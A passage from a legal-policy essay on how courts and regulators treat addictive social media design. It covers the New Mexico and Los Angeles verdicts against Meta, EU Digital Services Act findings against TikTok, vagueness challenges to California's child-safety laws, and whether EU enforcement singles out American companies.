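The cap would mainly affect the heaviest users. In New Mexico, the top 1% of teenagers by time on Facebook spent at least 290 minutes a day on it, or 145 hours in a 30-day month, so they would have to cut down by more than a third. Lubin argues that these users are the ones who matter, because the worst harm is concentrated among them and an average hides it. This is a reasonable argument for some cap, but not for choosing 90 hours over 70 or 110.

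A cap on hours is also hard to reconcile with Biedscheid's own view that the kind of use matters. A teenager who scrolls from midnight until 2:50 a.m. every night uses about 85 hours a month and stays within the limit, while one who spends 95 hours a month chatting with cousins in the afternoons exceeds it. The rule is easy to check once Meta knows a user's age. But federal children's privacy law restricts the data Meta can collect to find out, and the judgment relies heavily on age estimates.

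Meta may not introduce these measures soon. PBS News reported that the company has no deadline for introducing them and will appeal, and that they apply only in New Mexico. The five-year period stops running during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. Searchlight New Mexico reported that by late August Meta had asked permission to post a $1.8 billion bond.

### One young woman in Los Angeles

On 25 March 2026, a day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who said she had become addicted to the platforms as a child and blamed their design. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) quotes a campaigner who saw the two verdicts as the end of technology companies' "free rein to addict and harm children".

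Her case depended on negligence, a standard as open as nuisance but concerned with harm to one person. Jurors had to decide whether each company had failed to take reasonable care in designing or running its service, and whether that failure was a substantial factor in her harm. "Substantial" means more than remote or trivial, so the platforms didn't have to be the main cause. California's legislature and courts had settled the general test long before infinite scroll existed, and the jurors decided what it required of a social media company.

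The award was $6 million (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). In June, a judge rejected Meta's and Google's requests to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta then appealed (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

The jurors could not determine from evidence about average effects what two companies' products had done to one person over her childhood. Courts face the same difficulty whenever a smoker sues over lung cancer. They let jurors weigh the person's history alongside the general science, and accept that another jury might have decided differently.

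That limits what other companies can learn from the verdict. Most members of one jury blamed the design of two large platforms for a user's suffering, but the verdict doesn't set a reasonable number of notifications, and the next jury doesn't have to agree with it. The award is tiny for companies of this size. It matters because many other people have similar claims, and their lawyers now have a better idea of what a case might be worth.

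### A federal trial without a verdict

A federal jury trial in California in August 2026 could have produced a more general answer. A large group of states had sued Meta, and on 26 August the company agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen its protections for children to settle the claims of 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The deal ended the trial before Mark Zuckerberg could give his expected testimony, as Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) notes, and before the jury decided whether Meta had broken the law.

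Lawyers for the two sides therefore agreed on the rules themselves, subject to a judge's approval. Searchlight New Mexico compared the settlement's terms with Biedscheid's. Both block notifications overnight and during school hours and hide likes. The settlement adds prompts every 15 minutes while a teenager is using a Meta platform, and it has a default limit of two hours a day instead of a monthly cap.

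The two limits would restrict different people. Someone who spends five hours on Instagram every Saturday and Sunday, and none during the week, uses about 43 hours a month. She is far below New Mexico's cap but would hit the settlement's limit every weekend. The settlement's limit is also a default that can be changed, whereas New Mexico's 90-hour cap is mandatory. Neither figure follows from the finding that a design is unfair or a nuisance, since lawyers proposed New Mexico's cap and negotiated the settlement's limit.

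The cost to Meta also varied. New Mexico's Department of Justice told Searchlight that the state's trial had brought in more than eight times as much per resident as it would have received in the multistate case. Part of the difference arises because the settling states gave up the chance of a larger award to avoid the risk of getting nothing, while New Mexico still has to defend its award on appeal. Even so, a company trying to predict the cost of its conduct could have reached very different estimates depending on the state.

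### TikTok and Shein in Brussels

The European Commission both investigates the largest platforms and decides whether they have broken the EU's Digital Services Act, though EU courts can review its decisions. Article 25 of the Act bans interfaces that manipulate people, but the Commission's cases against TikTok's feed rest mainly on Articles 34 and 35. These articles require services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the serious risks they create, including risks to health and to children, and to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them.

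This lets the Commission ask whether TikTok looked for the danger and did enough about it. The Commission doesn't have to show that a countdown distorted anyone's decision or settle whether the choice of the next video is part of the interface, both of which would be difficult. Much of the work falls to TikTok, which is best placed to do it because it holds the data.

In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design broke these rules. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalised recommender. According to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the Commission thought that constantly rewarding users with new content could put them into "autopilot mode". It also faulted TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how much time minors spend on the app at night, and thought its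 screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. It suggested phasing out infinite scroll, adding effective breaks and adapting the recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

The Commission then issued two more sets of preliminary findings. In July, it concluded that TikTok had not done enough to keep minors safe. Chen (2026), in *EU says TikTok hasn’t done enough to ensure minors' safety*, put the possible fine at up to 6% of annual revenue. The November findings concern what the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* calls the "rabbit hole effect". Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that the Commission is concerned about users being repeatedly recommended similar videos on subjects such as sadness, isolation and body image, based on what they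 watched before.

That is almost exactly the case of the girl with the diet videos. Biedscheid found that recommendations could create "harmful feedback loops" but granted no relief on the algorithm, while the Commission is prepared to demand changes to a similar feed. The difference comes more from the law each was applying than from the evidence of harm. A statute gives the Commission power over recommender systems and lets it bring cases against TikTok's competitors under the same provisions.

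These findings are still preliminary. TikTok can examine the Commission's file and reply before any final decision, and it may offer binding commitments to settle the case. One case on addictive design has already ended with such commitments. In 2024, the Commission opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that gave users in France and Spain points for watching videos and inviting friends. TikTok withdrew the reward scheme from the EU and promised not to bring it back, so the Commission never had to say exactly when a reward becomes addictive.

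The Commission returned to rewards in February 2026, when it opened formal proceedings against the online retailer Shein. It is investigating the points and other rewards that Shein gives shoppers for engagement, along with the transparency of its recommender system and its controls on illegal products. Opening proceedings means only that the Commission has grounds to investigate. The case extends the idea of addictive design from feeds to shops. Ordinary loyalty schemes, such as a coffee shop's free drink after ten stamps, also reward people for coming back, so the Commission will need to explain what makes Shein's points worse.

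The weakness of the European approach is that no one can tell in advance what counts as enough. Suppose TikTok halved the number of teenagers who see ten videos about weight loss in a row. The Commission might consider that "effective", or it might want the number close to zero. Isola thinks the findings have implications for other large platforms with similar feeds, but those companies would have to guess at the target. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, welcomes the case and draws on Amnesty International's studies of how TikTok can lead children towards depressive and suicidal content. But Dittmer also wants clear, binding rules on design, so companies aren't the only ones dissatisfied with the broad standard.

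### Judging editorial choices after the fact

Critics of the American verdicts object that choosing what people see, and in what order, is editorial work. Newspapers put murders on the front page to sell more copies, and juries don't fine them for it. In 2018, no statute banned autoplay or limited how many notifications Meta could send. Jurors judged these features years later, when they knew what had happened, and in Los Angeles they did so with the injured person in front of them. Autoplay also does little damage unless the next video is worth watching, so jurors who rule against the design may partly be judging the videos.

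This objection applies more strongly to large awards than Biedscheid's caution about injunctions might suggest. He refused to order changes to the feed, but a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to change it anyway. It might remove anything a jury could dislike, including videos of people describing their recovery from an eating disorder. Pixel Envy suggests that Eric Goldman and Mike Masnick, who had feared the case would undermine Section 230, might be pleased with the judge's restraint. Large awards could still have some of the effect they feared.

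The usual reply is that tort and consumer law have always worked after the fact. No one had given the owner of the New Mexico corral a limit on flies. If a teddy bear's glass eyes come off in a baby's mouth, the toymaker can't defend itself by pointing out that no statute mentioned glass eyes. Legislators can't foresee every dangerous product, so the law requires companies to take reasonable care, and courts decide afterwards whether they did.

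Meta's documents also weaken the complaint about hindsight, because Meta's own staff had worried about these features and studied them before jurors considered them in 2026. Some of the documents contradicted what an ordinary user would have assumed. Lubin quotes a 2020 email about device blocks, according to which a "perm block" for offences such as sharing child exploitation imagery lasted "just one year".

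That reply works best for the claim that Meta misled people, because a company doesn't need a detailed rule to know that it shouldn't describe a product as safer than its own research suggests. It works less well for the design of a feed. The documents show that Meta knew some teenagers were losing sleep, but not what a reasonable company would have used instead of the existing ranking, or how much late-night use would have been tolerable.

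Using companies' internal research as evidence against them may also discourage them from doing it. A company that never measures how many teenagers its product keeps awake has no findings for a prosecutor to uncover. The European rules deal with this better, because Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires companies to assess such risks, and failing to do so is itself a breach.

Even with good research, someone has to decide how much harm is too much. Lubin describes a 2017 exchange in which Adam Mosseri, now the head of Instagram, wrote that 1.3% of Americans spending more than 30 hours a week on the app "sounds like a lot". The employee who had done the research replied that whether the group was big enough to justify a response was a judgement call. Courts have since been willing to make that judgement themselves, but they have not said what percentage would have been acceptable.

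## When is a law on recommendation too vague to be valid?

A company can lose a lawsuit under a standard that it could not have applied in advance, but in the United States it can also challenge the standard itself as void for vagueness. Courts may strike down a law on this ground if it gives no fair notice of what it forbids or encourages arbitrary enforcement. In 2025 and 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied this doctrine to two California laws meant to protect children online. It rejected the challenge to one law and blocked important parts of the other.

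### Fair notice, arbitrary enforcement and speech

American broadcasters may not air indecent material between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. For years, the Federal Communications Commission rarely objected to a single swear word. In 2004 it announced that one could be enough. It applied the new policy to programmes that had already aired, including two awards shows on Fox and an ABC police drama that showed a woman's bare buttocks for about seven seconds. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside the agency's orders, including fines of about $1.24 million against ABC's stations, because the broadcasters could not have known at the time that they were breaking the rule.

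In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a California law because it allowed arbitrary enforcement. The law required people who loitered or wandered on the streets to show "credible and reliable" identification if the police asked for it, and each officer could decide what met that standard. Police had stopped or arrested Edward Lawson, who liked long walks, about fifteen times in two years. The Court considered it even more important for a law to guide the people who enforce it than to give everyone else notice of what it prohibits.

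A law can be fairly imprecise and still be valid. An ordinance in Rockford, Illinois, forbade noise that "disturbs or tends to disturb" a school in session. In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the Supreme Court upheld it because people could judge a noise by its effect on the ordinary work of a particular school. The Court wrote that nobody can expect "mathematical certainty" from language. It also explained that laws affecting speech need more precision because people who can't tell where a limit is keep well away from it and leave lawful things unsaid. A platform that risks a fine for "harmful" recommendations may stop recommending anything about depression, including advice on where to get help.

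Courts usually tolerate more vagueness in rules for businesses, since a business can research the law or ask officials what it means. The Court said so in *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), when it upheld a village's licensing rule for shops that sold items for use with illegal drugs. A recommender belongs to a business but handles speech, so it isn't obvious which test a law about feeds has to meet.

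### "Materially detrimental" and "best interests"

California's legislature passed the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act unanimously in 2022. It covers businesses whose online services children under 18 are likely to use. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Netflix, sued before the Act took effect. In March 2026, Judge Milan Smith wrote for a unanimous panel in *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* that NetChoice was likely to win its vagueness challenge to five provisions. The panel kept those provisions blocked while the case continues. Four restrict the use of children's data, and the fifth restricts dark patterns.

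One provision forbids a business to use a child's personal information in a way it knows, or has reason to know, is "materially detrimental" to a child's physical health, mental health or well-being. California argued that the words have a plain meaning, roughly a meaningful harm to a child's physical or mental state or overall health and happiness. Its examples were putting a child in touch with an abuser and recommending tobacco or gambling. Smith thought these examples were extreme and did not settle difficult cases such as "sleep loss, distraction, or hurt feelings".

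Those are the harms people usually attribute to feeds. A company that sends a notification at eleven at night can predict that some teenagers will go to sleep later, but it cannot tell from the Act whether losing ten minutes of sleep is material or whether the loss would have to be an hour every night for a month.

The reference to "a child" adds to the problem, because harm to one child could be enough. A notification that keeps one in ten thousand child users awake for a night would affect 100 children on a service with a million child users. The Act allows penalties of up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. Smith concluded that the wording made subjective enforcement especially likely.

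The exceptions use the phrase "best interests of children". For example, a business may profile children by default if it has appropriate safeguards and can demonstrate a compelling reason that profiling is in their best interests. California borrowed the phrase from family law, where it has worked for a long time. But a judge who decides where a child should live hears about that child's parents, school and home, while a platform would have to decide in advance what is best for every child who might use its service. Profiling might help one lonely child find other chess players and worsen another's worry about her weight. Smith held that the phrase gives too little notice when businesses have to apply it on that scale.

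California also relied on the words "reason to know". A knowledge requirement can make a vague law clear enough when the uncertainty is about the facts. For example, a seller of pseudoephedrine, a cold remedy also used to make methamphetamine, can judge from the facts he knows whether a buyer is likely to make drugs. But the uncertainty in California's law was about the meaning of "material detriment", and a company can't know that it is causing material detriment until it knows what the term means.

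The Act defines a dark pattern as an interface with the substantial effect of "subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". One provision forbids using dark patterns to lead children into materially detrimental actions, to make them give up privacy protections, or to make them hand over more information than the service should need. Smith objected that the definition doesn't help a company work out which harms are material, but he did not hold that the definition itself was vague. The panel blocked all three prohibitions, although Smith identified nothing unclear in the last two. A law confined to those two might well survive.

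The panel lifted the rest of the order against the Act, including the part that blocked a duty to estimate users' ages, because NetChoice had not shown how the Act would apply to all the businesses it covers. Those might include ride-hailing and ticketing apps as well as social networks. Some provisions remain blocked because of an earlier ruling. The panel's decision revived much of the Act, but not the parts most relevant to manipulative recommendation.

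Timing partly explains why "materially detrimental" is too vague when New Mexico's nuisance statute, with wording at least as broad, supported an order for $567 million. NetChoice challenged the California Act before anyone had enforced it, so Smith had to judge the words without a particular feed to apply them to. The New Mexico judge ruled after a trial about what Meta had done and what it knew. Under *Hoffman Estates*, a company whose conduct a law clearly forbids can't object that the law might be unclear for someone else. Courts have also had centuries to give "nuisance" a meaning, although few of their decisions concern anything like a recommender.

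### What SB 976 calls an "addictive feed"

California's other law, the 2024 Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976), forbids companies to provide minors with an "addictive feed" unless a parent consents. At present it applies only when the company actually knows that the user is a minor. From January 2027, companies will have to take reasonable steps to determine users' ages, under rules that the state's attorney general must write.

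Despite the label, the definition of an addictive feed doesn't mention addiction. It has three main elements:

- The feed displays several pieces of media, together or one after another.
- Users of the service created or shared them.
- The service recommends, selects or prioritises them at least partly on the basis of information that the user provided or that is otherwise associated with the user or the user's device.

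There are seven exceptions. A service may still answer a search, deliver private messages and show posts by creators the user has expressly asked to see. It may also offer the next item in an existing series by the same creator, as long as the item doesn't play automatically.

NetChoice challenged this law as well. In September 2025, Judge Ryan Nelson (2025), writing for a different Ninth Circuit panel, rejected four vagueness objections in a separate case also named *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta*. NetChoice's broadest objection was that "addictive" is a pejorative word without a standard behind it. Nelson answered that the legislature may choose its own label, whether or not scientists would agree with it, because the law's definition doesn't depend on the label. He added that if the law had simply prohibited addictive algorithms, it "might feasibly be vague". By the same reasoning, a bare ban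 on manipulative recommendation would probably be vulnerable to a vagueness challenge.

NetChoice also claimed not to know whether a feed of posts from followed accounts counts as addictive. Nelson found it clear that such a feed is exempt unless the service also suggests posts based on other information about the user. NetChoice also objected to the law's scope. The law covers services that offer an addictive feed as a "significant part" of what they do and exempts feeds whose "primary purpose" is cloud storage. Nelson accepted that such phrases may produce close cases but found the criteria clear enough. Finally, NetChoice argued that the number of exceptions causes confusion, but it didn't point to any other exception that did.

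Nelson relied here on a distinction from earlier Supreme Court cases. A law is vague if nobody can tell what its criteria are, not merely because it can be hard to establish whether someone has met them. Suppose a feed mixes posts from followed accounts with a few suggested posts. An inspector might need the company's code to find out where the suggestions came from, but would know what to look for.

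The two Ninth Circuit rulings are in some tension, because "significant" is as much a matter of degree as "materially". But people who disagree about whether a feed is a significant part of a service can at least look at the same things, such as how much of the service it occupies and how many people use it. With material detriment, they may not even agree that hurt feelings count. The Design Code also made a company answerable for any one child's reaction, whereas the definition in SB 976 depends on how the service works.

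SB 976 has this clarity because its definition of an addictive feed doesn't depend on whether the feed is manipulative. Nobody enforcing it has to decide what the user would want on reflection, whether the company intended harm, or how much sleep is too much. But the definition covers a feed that uses a fifteen-year-old's data to learn that she likes plumbing and shows her how to fix taps, as well as one that learns she will watch strangers shouting in car parks. A service could probably still rank the shouting first for every teenager because it holds the attention of users in general, since that ranking would use no information about the individual teenager.

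The rule would matter more for the girl with the diet videos. Without a parent's consent, the platform could not use her pauses to choose what she sees next, even if no one could show that the videos harmed her. She could still search for the videos and follow the people who make them. The rule would not affect a streak in a language app or an adult's autoplay after midnight.

### When a feed counts as speech

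SB 976's survival also depends on whether personalising a feed is speech. If a law restricts speech because of its content, an American court applies strict scrutiny, under which the state must show that it has a compelling reason for the law and no less restrictive way to achieve its aim. If a law restricts speech without regard to content, the court applies intermediate scrutiny, which is easier for the state to satisfy. If personalising a feed isn't speech, neither form of scrutiny applies, and nor does the stricter version of the vagueness test.

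The Supreme Court came close to the question in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how platforms could moderate posts. The Court sent both cases back to lower courts, but said that a platform expresses itself when it removes or demotes posts under its own standards, much as a newspaper does when it chooses what to print. In a footnote, it left open whether this also applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, "giving them the content they appear to want". Masnick (2026), in *Judge Says Florida’s Social Media Law Is “Literally Impossible” To Obey*, reports that in the Florida case, which is still unresolved, the trial judge again described moderation as protected speech in June 2026 but refused to rule for either side without a trial.

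Nelson treated expressiveness as a matter of degree. An algorithm that carries out human editorial directions is more likely to be expressive, while one that only responds to users' behaviour probably isn't. Deciding where a feed falls between the two requires evidence about how it works, which NetChoice couldn't supply for all its members. Meta, TikTok and Google therefore sued individually and described their own systems.

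On 5 August 2026, in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, the trial judge, Edward Davila (2026), refused to block the rules on personalised feeds. Each company had claimed that its feed expresses a message, which Davila paraphrased as "we think you will find this content interesting". He replied that the companies use each user's history to predict what that user will find interesting, rather than deciding it themselves, so the feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

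The companies argued that their feeds express human judgment because their people choose the algorithms' goals. Davila held that choosing to maximise engagement is not in itself a message. The companies also argued that moderation and personalisation are too closely connected to separate, but Davila disagreed after going through the stages of each system. At the moderation stage, people write rules against content such as nudity or hate speech, and those rules express a moral view. Personalisation then ranks what remains according to the user's data. SB 976 restricts only personalisation, so a platform can still remove whatever it objects to. Davila also thought the law does not deny minors access to information, because they can still search for any video.

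Davila found no speech in the feeds, so he considered YouTube's vagueness claim under the ordinary test. SB 976 sets a default limit of one hour a day on a minor's addictive feed, which only a "verified parent" can change. YouTube complained that the law doesn't define "verified". Davila rejected the claim because a legal dictionary defines "verify" as confirming that something is true. Companies therefore know what they have to confirm, though they may reasonably wonder which documents to ask for.

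The two courts' decisions on SB 976 have produced an unexpected combination:

| Rule for minors | Reasoning | Position after the August 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| No personalised feed without a parent's consent | The companies have not shown that their feeds are expressive | California may enforce it |
| Like counts hidden by default | Restricts what a platform may tell users about a post, and fails strict scrutiny | Blocked |
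| Accounts private by default | Doesn't depend on what a post says, and passes intermediate scrutiny | California may enforce it |
| No notifications at certain hours by default | The trial court blocked it and California did not appeal | Blocked |
| Age checks from 2027 | Nelson's panel considered a challenge premature without the detailed rules | Undecided |

This is almost the reverse of the New Mexico order, which restricted notifications and like counts but not the feed. Both judges exempted part of a platform's design to protect speech, but they treated different parts as speech.

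Davila's reasoning is open to question because, unlike a mirror, a ranking formula has weights that someone at the platform chooses. It is not obvious why a rule against nudity expresses a view but a decision to give extra weight to videos that people call worth their time does not. Davila would presumably answer that such a weight still concerns users' reactions rather than the videos' content. That answer is less convincing if the company favours educational videos because it thinks teenagers should see more of them.

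On Nelson's spectrum, a company that adds judgments of this kind moves towards protected speech, while one that pursues engagement alone has the weakest claim to protection. This could encourage platforms to take more responsibility for what they recommend, but it could also lead them to add a token editorial rule for their lawyers to cite. An order to rank by well-being is therefore probably riskier for legislators than a ban on using certain data, because it dictates what the platform should value.

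The comparison with a mirror also makes the feed sound more passive than it is, which fits poorly with the reason for passing the law. A girl who pauses on a few diet videos and then gets a week of them is not seeing an accurate reflection. Davila himself observed that recommenders may promote content encouraging self-harm even though the companies condemn it in their own standards. His legal conclusion requires only that the company isn't expressing anything by the reflection, whether or not it is accurate.

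Companies also face a risk if they persuade a court that they act as editors. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another federal appeals court treated TikTok's recommendations as the company's own speech and concluded that Section 230, which protects platforms from liability for users' posts, did not cover them. If a platform describes itself as an editor to defeat a statute, an injured user who sues may use that description against it.

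Davila's order is preliminary, and he wrote that more evidence could still show that the provisions are unconstitutional. Later in August, he refused to suspend the provisions during the companies' appeal. MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026) quotes his finding that the companies had not shown that complying in the meantime would cause irreparable harm. The companies then asked the Ninth Circuit to intervene, according to MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026). In October, California urged that court to uphold the restrictions, arguing that personalised feeds are habit-forming and harm children, as MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026) reports.

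### Legal certainty in Europe

The EU's Court of Justice requires legal certainty, though EU law has no doctrine called "void for vagueness". Rules must be clear enough for people to know their obligations, especially where a breach can lead to a penalty. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also forbids convicting people of acts that weren't offences when they committed them, and the Court has applied this principle to fines in competition law.

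The main test is whether the penalty was foreseeable, and a law applied to large companies can pass it fairly easily, even if a business needs a lawyer to understand the law. AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, organised meetings for a cartel of chemical manufacturers but sold no chemicals itself. At the time, the EU courts had not yet ruled on whether such a consultancy could break the ban on cartels. The Court of Justice still upheld its fines in 2015, because the firm should have expected, if necessary after taking legal advice, that the broadly worded ban would cover it. TikTok would therefore probably need a stronger defence than the lack of any earlier fine for leading users into rabbit holes.

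The size of a fine must also be foreseeable, but only approximately. In a 2008 case brought by the chemical company Evonik Degussa, the Court rejected the complaint that the Commission had too much freedom to set cartel fines of up to 10% of turnover, because a careful company could predict the method and the order of magnitude. The Digital Services Act caps fines at 6%, so a similar complaint about it seems unlikely to succeed.

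These precedents come from competition law, where companies had decades of decisions to consult, but Article 25 of the Digital Services Act is much newer. A platform might have a stronger case if the Commission fined it for failing to meet an unannounced target, such as a maximum number of similar videos in a row. Winning that case would more likely overturn or reduce the fine than invalidate the article. American courts can block a vague law before anyone enforces it, as the Ninth Circuit did with parts of the Design Code, while EU courts more often define a broad term as cases arise.

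The Commission can't supply all the missing detail itself. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, may let the Commission supplement or amend only non-essential elements of a law, through "delegated acts". The law must set out the aims, content, scope and duration of this power. In 2012, the Court of Justice annulled rules on EU sea patrols that the Council had adopted under an older procedure with a similar limit. The rules let border guards stop and search ships. The Court held that such powers involve political choices and affect fundamental rights, so legislators have to decide on them.

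Deciding which feeds are manipulative also looks like a political choice, and it affects freedom of expression. A European law that banned "addictive design" and left the Commission to define it by delegated act would be vulnerable. A law that named the forbidden features and let the Commission adjust the length of a compulsory pause would be much safer. The fate of a law that let the Commission add features to the list is harder to predict, and would probably depend on how closely the law specified what a feature must do to qualify.

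Existing laws give the Commission little power of this kind over manipulation. Under the Digital Services Act, it can adopt delegated acts on matters such as how to count a platform's users and how auditors should work, but for Article 25 it can only issue guidelines. The AI Act lets it amend the list of high-risk uses but not the prohibitions in Article 5. The Commission can use guidelines to tell companies what it will look for, and if a company followed them, it would have to justify treating that company differently from others. But guidelines don't bind the EU's courts, which could still decide that Article 25 forbids more than the Commission had said, or less.

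## Do vague standards lead to selective enforcement?

Selective enforcement means applying a law to some violators and not to others in the same position, for reasons that have no basis in the law. Regulators always have to choose which feeds to investigate, because they don't have enough investigators for all of them. It is sensible to start with the service that does the most damage, but starting with one because its owner gave money to the opposing political party is selective enforcement. A vague law makes it easier to present that as a sensible choice.

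### Where officials get to choose

Suppose a country bans "manipulative recommendation". Five video apps operate there, four foreign and one domestic, and all have autoplay, notifications and a feed that adapts to where users pause. An official could make a plausible case against any of them.

An official enforcing a vague standard has to decide which company to pursue. If he wants to punish opponents, he can pick the app whose owner supports the opposition. If he wants to protect local industry, he can leave the domestic app until last. If he is running for governor, he will probably want an app that most parents have heard of.

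The enforcer also chooses which feature to attack. If the foreign apps depend on infinite scroll and the domestic one on streaks, a case against infinite scroll hurts only the foreign apps. A politician may care more about the ranking, since it affects how many people see criticism of the government.

The law lets the enforcer decide what counts as harm, which could be lost sleep, anger, false news or the silencing of popular opinions. A case about one grieving family brings the enforcer more publicity than a case about two million people who each lose ten minutes a night.

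Finally, the official chooses what to demand. A settlement is a private bargain, so the company may agree to things that no court would order, such as building a data centre in his state or changing how it moderates political posts. He may also prefer a large payment to a change in the notification settings, because the payment would get more press coverage.

### What companies do before anyone sues

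A company that fears being singled out may change its behaviour even if no regulator ever brings a case. Suppose autoplay earns a company €10 million a year, and its lawyers estimate a 2% chance each year that a regulator will single out the company and fine it €1 billion. The expected fine is €20 million a year, so the company switches autoplay off, even if its lawyers think autoplay is probably lawful.

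But suppose the company believes that better relations with the government would cut the risk to 0.5%. The expected cost falls to €5 million, so the company keeps autoplay. It might improve those relations by showing people less criticism of ministers, which would leave viewers with worse news and the same autoplay. These figures are invented, but they show why selective enforcement is worse than strict enforcement. Selective enforcement gives the company a reason to please the official instead of obeying the law.

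Pressure from regulators can also achieve a law's aims without a ruling. Isola's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* compares the annual risk reports that TikTok and Meta must write under the EU's Digital Services Act. TikTok's 2023 report listed ten risks, none of them about excessive use. The European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024, and that year's report added a category for online well-being, with measures such as a default screen-time setting of 60 minutes a day for minors. Isola doubts that the timing was a coincidence. Meta also came under investigation in spring 2024, but its 2025 reports still had no separate category for mental well-being.

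### Counting the European cases

American politicians accuse the EU of singling out American companies. In July 2026, 25 members of Congress urged President Trump to act against EU digital policies that they said unfairly target US firms (Foo, 2026, *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*). Three days later, Trump announced a trade investigation and accused the EU of "robbing" American companies (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*).

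The European Commission publishes a list of the very large services it supervises under the Digital Services Act, with the main steps it has taken against each. On 6 November 2026, the list contained 24 companies, counting LinkedIn separately from its owner Microsoft and WhatsApp separately from Meta. It also included Stripchat, a pornography site that the Commission no longer classes as very large. The Commission had opened proceedings against 12 of the 24. The list gives each company's European office, not its home country, so the table below groups companies by where they or their owners are based. Shein now has its headquarters in Singapore, but the table lists it as Chinese, as does the law professor Peers (2026).

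| Home country | Companies on the list | Proceedings opened against | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 | Meta, Snap, X | X, €120 million |
| Netherlands, with an American owner | 1 | Booking.com | None |
| China | 4 | AliExpress, Shein, Temu, TikTok | AliExpress, €550 million; Temu, €200 million |
| EU | 4 | Stripchat, XNXX, XVideos | None |
| Canada | 1 | Pornhub | None |

The Commission has opened proceedings against all four Chinese companies and three of the four European ones, but only three of the 14 American ones, or four of 15 if Booking.com is included. Four of the American companies joined the list in 2026, so the Commission has had little time to investigate them. Without them, it has still opened proceedings against only three of the remaining ten. The Commission has fined Chinese companies €750 million, or 86% of the €870 million total. It fined AliExpress the day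 before Foo reported on the letter from Congress.

This count gives little support to the charge that the Commission singles out American companies when it enforces the Act. But it doesn't settle the matter, because selective enforcement means treating companies in the same position differently, and the three European companies are all pornography sites. No European social network is on the list, so nobody can check whether the Commission would have treated a European equivalent of Instagram more gently. The count also gives every case equal weight, although the Commission has pursued Meta much harder than Snap. A month after the list's last update, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) added scam advertisements to its complaints against Meta.

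TikTok and Meta are a closer comparison. The Commission reached preliminary findings on TikTok's addictive design just under two years after opening its case, and on Meta's just over two years after. According to MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026), the findings against Meta concerned the same four features as those against TikTok, including infinite scroll and personalised recommendations. The Commission therefore treated a Chinese and an American company much the same way for similar designs.

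YouTube's treatment is harder to explain. It has autoplay, notifications and a personalised feed, and about 417 million monthly users in the EU, three times as many as TikTok. The Commission has sent it five requests for information since 2023 but has opened no proceedings. There may be good reasons, such as better safeguards or a shortage of staff, but none appear in the list. Similarly, Amazon's store has more users than AliExpress or Temu but has received only requests for information. Perhaps the Chinese shops sell more dangerous goods. If the Commission is biased, these two comparisons suggest that it favours American companies over Chinese ones, rather than European companies over American ones.

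The choice of remedy varies too. On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X and accepted binding commitments from TikTok. Both cases partly concerned the public archives of advertisements that large platforms must keep. The outcomes probably differed because TikTok offered to repair its archive while X fought the case. But under the Act, the Commission "may" accept an offer and doesn't have to, so a company can't know in advance whether a good offer will spare it a fine.

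### What the American government objects to

The fine against X is the first under the Act to be challenged in the EU's General Court, and the American government has asked to join the case on X's side. The Commission imposed the fine partly because it considered X's blue checkmarks a deceptive design. But the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) concentrates on how far EU law reaches. It objects that the Commission looked behind X's corporate structure to Elon Musk himself and to his other companies, which are unrelated to the platform. This complaint about overreach could be right even if the Commission had treated every company alike.

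Trump made a different kind of complaint the day after the EU fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that applies to a few very large companies, most of them American. Such a law can affect mainly American companies even if officials enforce it evenly, because lawmakers chose which companies it would cover.

Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, quote a Commission spokesman who insists that the Commission enforces its laws "objectively, transparently and with a solid case". American pressure could also make enforcement selective in the opposite direction, in favour of American companies. The DSA Observatory's *Waiting for the DSA's Big Enforcement Moment* (2025) discussed why the Commission had not yet fined anyone, and considered geopolitics as part of the answer. The Commission fined X nine days later. Even so, it has a reason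 to go slowly against American companies while it is negotiating over tariffs, and platforms' broad duty to take "reasonable" measures makes it easy to do so without explaining itself.

### The FTC and Media Matters

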